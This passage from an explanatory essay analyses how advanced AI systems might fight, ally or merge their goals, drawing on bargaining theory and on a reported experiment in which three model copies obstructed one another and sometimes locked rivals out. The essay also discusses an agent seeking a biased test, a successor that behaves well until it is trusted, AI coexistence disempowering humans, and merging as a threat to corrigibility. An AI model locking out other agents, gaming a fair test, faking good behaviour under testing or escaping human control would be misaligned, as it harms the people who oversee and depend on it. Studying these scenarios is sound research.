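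| Bargaining cannot prevent the conflict | Gains from trade may allow several systems to survive |

The second assumption makes the attack automatic. Suppose the front-runner values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. If a failed attack were no worse for it than peace, any chance of victory would justify an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker and leaving each system unsure whether it is ahead.

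They defend the last assumption with a version of Fearon's argument about promises. A rival has little reason to make concessions to the front-runner, because the front-runner would still gain by attacking afterwards. They acknowledge that trade could change the result, but the argument is plausible for two systems that have nothing to trade and no way to bind themselves.

The paper appears to have remained a draft, since the Center for AI Safety's profile *Simon Goldstein* lists it without a journal. Goldstein's later journal article on war between AI and humanity centres on bargaining.

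### When weaker agents join forces

To be the only survivor, a front-runner must defeat every rival. If it had a 92% chance of defeating each of 29 rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only about a 9% chance of defeating them all. But rivals that run the same software may share a weakness, so an attack that works against one could work against all. In that case, its chance of defeating them all would stay close to 92%.

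Rivals can improve their chances by fighting together. Suppose the front-runner has 2 units of resources, three rivals have 1 each, and m = 2. If the front-runner can fight them one at a time without losing strength, it has an 80% chance of winning each fight and a 51% chance of winning all three. If the rivals pool their resources, it faces 3 units, and its chance of beating them falls to 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%.

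Alliances can also speed up defence in a close race, but they do little against a long lead. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence 3 days, and two rivals are 15 and 40 days behind the front-runner. The first can defend itself by day 18, but the second would not be ready until day 43, after the attack. If the first could share its finished defence, both would be safe. With a lead of 60 days and an attack time of 6, however, no rival would be ready to form an alliance before the attack.

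Allies must also trust one another, because each would prefer the others to do the fighting and the winners still have to divide what they gain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe overall. But if managing disputes within a group uses up resources, putting everyone in a single group is generally not the most efficient arrangement.

### Whether to expect one dominant AI or many

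The argument for one dominant system is that a small early lead can become decisive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a project has a six-month lead over its nearest competitor. The leading system progresses slowly for nine months, then reaches a crossover point and becomes strongly superintelligent by month 12, three months before its competitor reaches the crossover point. This pattern of slow and then fast progress makes no difference in the simple lag-attack-defence model, but it does if the chance of victory depends on relative strength.

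Under the contest success function, a given lead in time brings a higher chance of winning when systems improve faster. Suppose all systems improve at the same rate, one is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and m = 2. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as that rival and would win 67% of the time. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable and would win 98% of the time.

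Those who expect many systems to coexist can argue that improvement may not be so fast. Training a new model takes time, supplies of computing power and electricity are limited, and each further improvement may be harder to find. In a close race, the rivals are also improving and have a strong reason to unite against a system that threatens to overtake them all.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours attackers, because critical infrastructure can run for years on software with known flaws and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on research suggesting that this advantage may shrink as attackers and defenders both invest more. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker's flaw is still open 99% of the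 time, but if the defender finds and fixes all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. AI that searches for flaws could therefore end up helping defenders, provided they fix what they find.

Much of the disagreement is over how long an attack would take. A three-month lead is long if the front-runner can disable its rivals' computers in a few days, but short if it has to acquire enough money or political influence to shut them down, which could take years. The model shows why the length of an attack matters, but it provides no evidence about what that length would be.

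Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many surviving systems would be safer for people than one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a lone survivor would have a 90% chance of not sharing them, whereas about 10% of a large population would share them. This assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', which is doubtful if developers train them in similar ways. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become casualties of long conflicts between AI systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that many competing systems could disempower people as one could, just as chimpanzees have no say in the world even though no single human rules it.

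### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic observed a small conflict of this kind when it gave three copies of the same model access to a shared machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models soon concluded that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them, and began to obstruct them in return. Some episodes were never settled. Anthropic classified the rest as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.

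With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but in some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action more quickly. In the lag-attack-defence model, the first successful attack decides the matter permanently, whereas in these episodes the winning agent gave up its victory, so the ability to impose a decision did not determine the outcome.

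Fearon's explanations fit parts of the experiment. The agents did not know one another's instructions, and truces became possible when they recognised that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. The prize was also hard to divide, since each agent wanted the whole program in its own language. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents solved this by testing which version performed best, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent assigned Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. This resembles the problem of agreeing on a standard of fairness, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes.

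A truce also did not always produce a single decision about the language. The agents could agree to stop fighting, and they often asked a person to intervene. Withdrawal, by contrast, left one agent free to decide without defeating anyone.

The experiment shows that models given the same conflicting instructions can behave very differently, and that agents with no lasting hostility can start fighting each other. The 120 episodes repeat one scenario, so they give a fairly precise estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in it, but a much weaker one of how often the model would reach a truce elsewhere. The agents were copies that started together, so none had a long lead. They could undo their attacks, and losing meant only failing at an assigned task. A system that expected an attack to be permanent, or that cared strongly about its own goal, would have more reason to strike first and less reason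 to give up a victory. A closer test of the conflict models would use different AI models, give one a head start and make some losses irreversible within the simulation.

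## Merging several agents' goals into one

Two agents that might fight over resources could instead build a new agent to serve them both, give it everything they have and shut down. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AI systems might find this attractive. The new agent would maximise a weighted average of the original agents' utilities. No agreement would need enforcing, because only one agent would be making choices.

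### Why merging might use fewer resources than trading

Dai compares the agents to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but add agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's. An AI system that wanted only what the agents had agreed on would have no such interests, and the agents would need to check its goal only once, while they were building it.

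Suppose two agents gain 10 per round from cooperating. Trading uses up 2 of that each round in bargaining and enforcement, while merging uses up 20 once, to check the joint agent. Merging is therefore better only if they cooperate for more than ten rounds. If the joint agent also lost 3 per round to agency costs, as a merged company might, merging would always be worse.

In a later post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that companies stop growing at a certain size because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. If all the workers were AI systems that shared the chief executive's goals, most of those costs would disappear. Judging by output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one system shouldn't run the whole economy. But a shared goal removes only the costs that come from conflicting interests. In the models of scattered information,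 a centre with exactly the same goals as the agents still did worse than they did if it knew too little. A merged agent would receive all the original agents' information but would still have to process it.

Dai also suggests that a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one. Many agents may find it harder to agree on a merger than two would. In the earlier example, where any two agents could earn 6 and all three could earn 8, two of them could do better by merging without the third, however the three split the 8.

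Agents that cannot build a successor might instead rewrite their own goals to match one another's. They would need a trusted third party to check that everyone had made the change. Dai points out that the process could stop with two large groups, because no third party would be left to check them.

Agents with identical goals would still choose separately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies when two agents with the same utility function can count as one agent that chooses both actions. In the game Hi-lo, for example, two agents could get stuck on the option with the lower payoff, which a single agent controlling both choices would never pick.

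### Combining goals with fixed weights

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a joint goal has to be a weighted sum of the individual goals. The main condition, as Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, is that if every agent finds option x at least as good as option y, the joint goal must also rank x at least as high as y. The joint utility must then have the form

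U = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where b is any number and none of the weights a₁ to aₙ is negative. The number b makes no difference to any choice, so only the weights matter.

The theorem assumes that the agents and their joint successor all maximise expected utility, and that they agree on how likely each outcome is. It does not determine the weights, and even a weight of zero for one agent satisfies the condition. The agents also have to agree on a scale for their utilities. Multiplying agent 1's utilities by ten does not change its own choices, but gives it ten times as much influence on the joint successor.

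LessWrong's *values handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander. One superintelligent AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to make thumbtacks, and both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as one system that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander sees two advantages over dividing the territory. The merged system can use each resource for whatever it suits best without trading, and it can present a united front to any third party.

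To see the first advantage, suppose there are two regions with 10 units of material each. A unit from region 1 makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit from region 2 makes one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each region, the result is 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks. A merged system with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 compares the value of each use:

| | Value as paperclips | Value as thumbtacks | What the merged system makes |
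|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from region 1 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | Paperclips |
| One unit from region 2 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | Thumbtacks |

It makes 30 of each, which is a better outcome by both original goals. The two AIs could get the same result by swapping territory, but they would have to negotiate the swap and trust each other to respect the new border.

However, weights of 60–40 do not guarantee a 60–40 mix. If every unit of resources made either one paperclip or one thumbtack, the merged system would make only paperclips, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The thumbtack AI would have done better to keep a small territory. The division is exactly 60–40 if each AI's utility is the logarithm of the quantity it gets, so that each extra item is worth less than the one before. Agents that merge therefore need to work out what division the weights will produce.

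Equal weights can also fail to settle a choice. In the data-format game, the two agents' payoffs add up to 3 whether both use A or both use B, so a joint agent with equal weights is indifferent between the two. The original agents could instruct it to toss a coin, just as they could toss one when deciding separately.

### When the agents disagree about what will happen

AI systems from different developers may differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. Dai suggested averaging the beliefs and the utilities separately. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the agents can often do better, by their own estimates, if each agent's weight changes over time.

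In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, but neither cares about the colour. A robot that averaged their beliefs and gave them equal weights would cut the cake in half, for a payoff of 20 each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

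No robot with fixed weights can follow this plan reliably. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob always does.

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. They prove that a Pareto-optimal joint agent must judge what is good for each party by that party's beliefs, and must shift priority towards whoever better predicted what it observes. In the two-party case, party 1's new weight is

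w₁P₁/(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the old weights and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the parties gave to the observation, given the joint agent's own actions. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it to Bob. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but here it revises whose goals count for more. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

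Now suppose party A gives some event a probability of 0.8 and party B gives it 0.4. They start with equal weights. If the event occurs, A's new weight is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

If the event does not occur, A's weight is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Probability according to A | 80% | 20% |
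| Probability according to B | 40% | 60% |
| A's weight afterwards | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| B's weight afterwards | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Both parties accept this beforehand because each expects to win the bet. Suppose the joint agent divides 100 hours of computing time and each party's utility is the logarithm of its hours, so each party's share of the hours equals its weight. A expects 0.8 × 66.7 + 0.2 × 25 = 58.3 hours on average, and B expects 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.6 × 75 = 58.3 hours. With fixed weights, each would get 50 hours. The two expectations add up to more than 100 because A and B disagree, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

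The shifts accumulate. If ten such events are independent and eight of them occur, as A would predict, the weights end up at about 28 to 1 in A's favour. If only four occur, as B would predict, they end up at about 46 to 1 in B's favour. A party whose predictions are consistently wrong therefore loses nearly all its influence over the agent it helped to build.

This assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has seen evidence that A has not, A should revise its estimate before betting. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests that A might give up some weight in exchange for B's information.

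### Why the loser may want to withdraw

If the event occurs, B is left with 33 hours and might hope to get 50 from a new agreement. A complete merger prevents B from seeking one because the original B no longer exists. But in Critch and Russell's model the parties can be people, companies or nations, which usually continue to exist after they build a joint system. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the parties remain willing to honour it once the bets are settled.

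The possibility of withdrawal can also stop the agents from making the bet. Suppose B can force a return to equal shares whenever it loses. A then gets 50 hours if the event occurs and 25 if it does not. A expects this to average 45 hours, less than the 50 it would get with fixed weights, so it refuses the bet. A joint agent that shifts its weights therefore needs its founders to stay, unlike delegates, who needed a way to leave because it restrained a centre that might exploit them.

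### Bargaining over the starting weights

Parties that merge their goals must still bargain over the starting weights. Critch notes that a joint agent can be Pareto-optimal even if it ignores one party completely. But a party would reject weights that give it less than it could get without an agreement, whether by working alone or, as in the example with paperclips and thumbtacks, by fighting.

Suppose agent 1 could get 40 hours of computing time without an agreement and agent 2 could get 10, while a joint agent would have 100. If each agent's share again equals its weight, both gain from any weight for agent 1 between 40% and 90%. Agent 1 may think it fair to divide the extra 50 hours equally, which would give it 65 hours and agent 2 35. Agent 2 may think equal weights are fair, which would give each 50. If each insists on its own standard, they do not merge.

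*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) explains when this problem arises. Most proposed standards of fairness never select an outcome that could be improved for one agent without harming another, and they do not depend on which agent is called agent 1. In a symmetric bargaining problem, all such standards select the same outcome. In an asymmetric one, they can rule out clearly unreasonable outcomes but may select different ones from those that remain.

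Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation describes a similar weakness in a plan for avoiding threats. Each agent commits to accepting a particular split, but the plan fails if the agents calculate the split by different rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Clifton suggests committing to a more flexible procedure, such as alternating offers. This would tolerate small differences, but the agents would still have to agree on the procedure.

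Agents also have a reason to misrepresent what they could get alone. If agent 2 convinces agent 1 that it could get 30 hours alone instead of 10, only 30 extra hours remain to be divided, and agent 2's share under agent 1's standard rises from 35 hours to 45. Critch lists this incentive among the unsolved problems, along with the risk that parties will misreport their beliefs.

More recent work does not assume that advanced AI systems would solve these problems. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) suggests that AI systems might bargain, for example, over the contents of a jointly trained successor's model specification, the document that sets out how the successor should behave. Agents in the model can make conditional commitments, such as demanding everything if the other side would give in and otherwise accepting no less than half, but they may still lock in incompatible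 demands.

Developers could find it easier to agree on a joint system early. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers at that stage know too little about the future to tell which arrangement would favour them, while the benefit of avoiding conflict is clear. But a joint system would still need a rule for trading off their goals, and developers that knew they were ahead would probably ask for more weight for their own.

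### Checking what the merged agent will do

Dai expects the agents to find it easier to check a new system they build together than to prove what an existing one is running. Both can watch the whole process and withhold their resources until they are satisfied. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* also describes agents that let others inspect copies of them, and agents that build a successor whose goal is to follow a treaty. It adds that strategic pressures early in the development of advanced AI could lead to conflict anyway.

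Watching the construction is enough only if the agents can understand what they are building, which is difficult if the successor is a neural network. Testing the successor beforehand helps, but one that recognised the test could behave well until the transfer. Better tools for interpreting neural networks would strengthen Dai's argument, and AI systems might be able to develop them.

The stronger party has more reason to worry that the merger will go wrong. Suppose the two agents agree on 65 and 35 hours, and each cares only about its average number of hours. If the new agent might betray one of them and leave it with nothing, agent 1 should merge only if it thinks its chance of being the victim is below 38%, because it is certain of 40 hours without merging. Agent 2 could accept a chance of up to 71%, because it would have only 10 hours without merging.

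### When there is no explicit goal to combine

A further objection is that neural networks do not contain a utility function that someone could copy out and add to another network's. A language model's tendencies are spread over billions of parameters and may not amount to consistent preferences. If they do not, there are no utility functions to combine using the formula in Harsanyi's theorem.

One reply is that agents can coordinate without explicit utility functions. Dai's later post gives the example of many copies of an AI system that all try to do what one person wants. But these copies have no conflicting goals to merge, so the example doesn't explain how systems that serve different people would combine.

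Agents can merge their goals by writing down a compromise and training a successor to follow it. DiGiovanni's model allows for this and does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility. However, the compromise may be vague about cases nobody foresaw, and the trained successor may not behave as the compromise describes. Merging would then lose some of its advantage over trading, because the original agents could no longer check the successor's goal once and rely on it from then on.

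### Merging with an agent that people can correct

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change how they work. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argues that a corrigible system probably could not merge with a non-corrigible one, or even with one that is corrigible in a different way. Suppose system 1's owner can shut it down at any time, while system 2 accepts no outside control. Keeping the off switch in the merged agent would let system 1's owner stop it from pursuing system 2's goals, but removing the switch would leave the owner without control.

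Dai concludes that safety methods that keep AI systems competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate with other AI systems. Otherwise systems that can merge might outcompete those that cannot.

When both systems have human owners, the owners could negotiate the merger themselves and share control of the joint system. For example, it could stop whenever either owner asked. This would preserve each owner's power to prevent harm, but either could also demand more weight for their own goals by threatening to stop the system. Requiring both owners to agree to a stop would remove that threat, but neither owner could stop the system alone. These arrangements don't help with a system that refuses all human control, so Dai's objection remains strongest there.

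In the same post, Dai considers people left out of a merger. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws with one another as with people. Dai replies that AI systems that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on the machines needing the laws that protect human property.

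### How far the argument applies to current systems

The mathematical results apply to any agents that meet their assumptions, but it is uncertain how closely language models meet them. The argument for merging also applies only to agents that control their own resources, can commit them permanently, and care enough about their goals to build a successor that will pursue them. Today's agents mostly work for companies and people who can give them new instructions, so a merger in the near future would more likely be an agreement between developers or governments to build one system. Critch and Russell had such agreements in mind and hoped that attractive terms for joint ownership would make nations less likely to race.

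None of the language-model experiments discussed so far let agents build a successor or change their own goals, but some support the premise that trading uses up resources. In the simulated market, for example, agents that had to sign a contract for each trade completed far fewer trades than agents that only exchanged messages.

The mediator experiments come closest to designing a joint agent, because the models wrote the rule one party would use to decide for all of them. But the mediator played a single simple game, and agents that disliked its rule could refuse to use the mediator. Bargaining over a joint goal would probably be harder, because an agent could argue for whichever standard of fairness gave it more weight, just as the agent assigned Rust looked for a test that favoured Rust.

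An experimenter could test the proposal by giving two agents conflicting tasks and separate computing budgets. The agents could divide the work, trade, or write instructions for one successor that would take over both budgets. The experimenter could then compare the successor's results with what each agent had expected, to see whether the agents could specify a compromise. The experimenter could also vary how reliably the successor followed its instructions, to see how much the agents cared about being able to check it.
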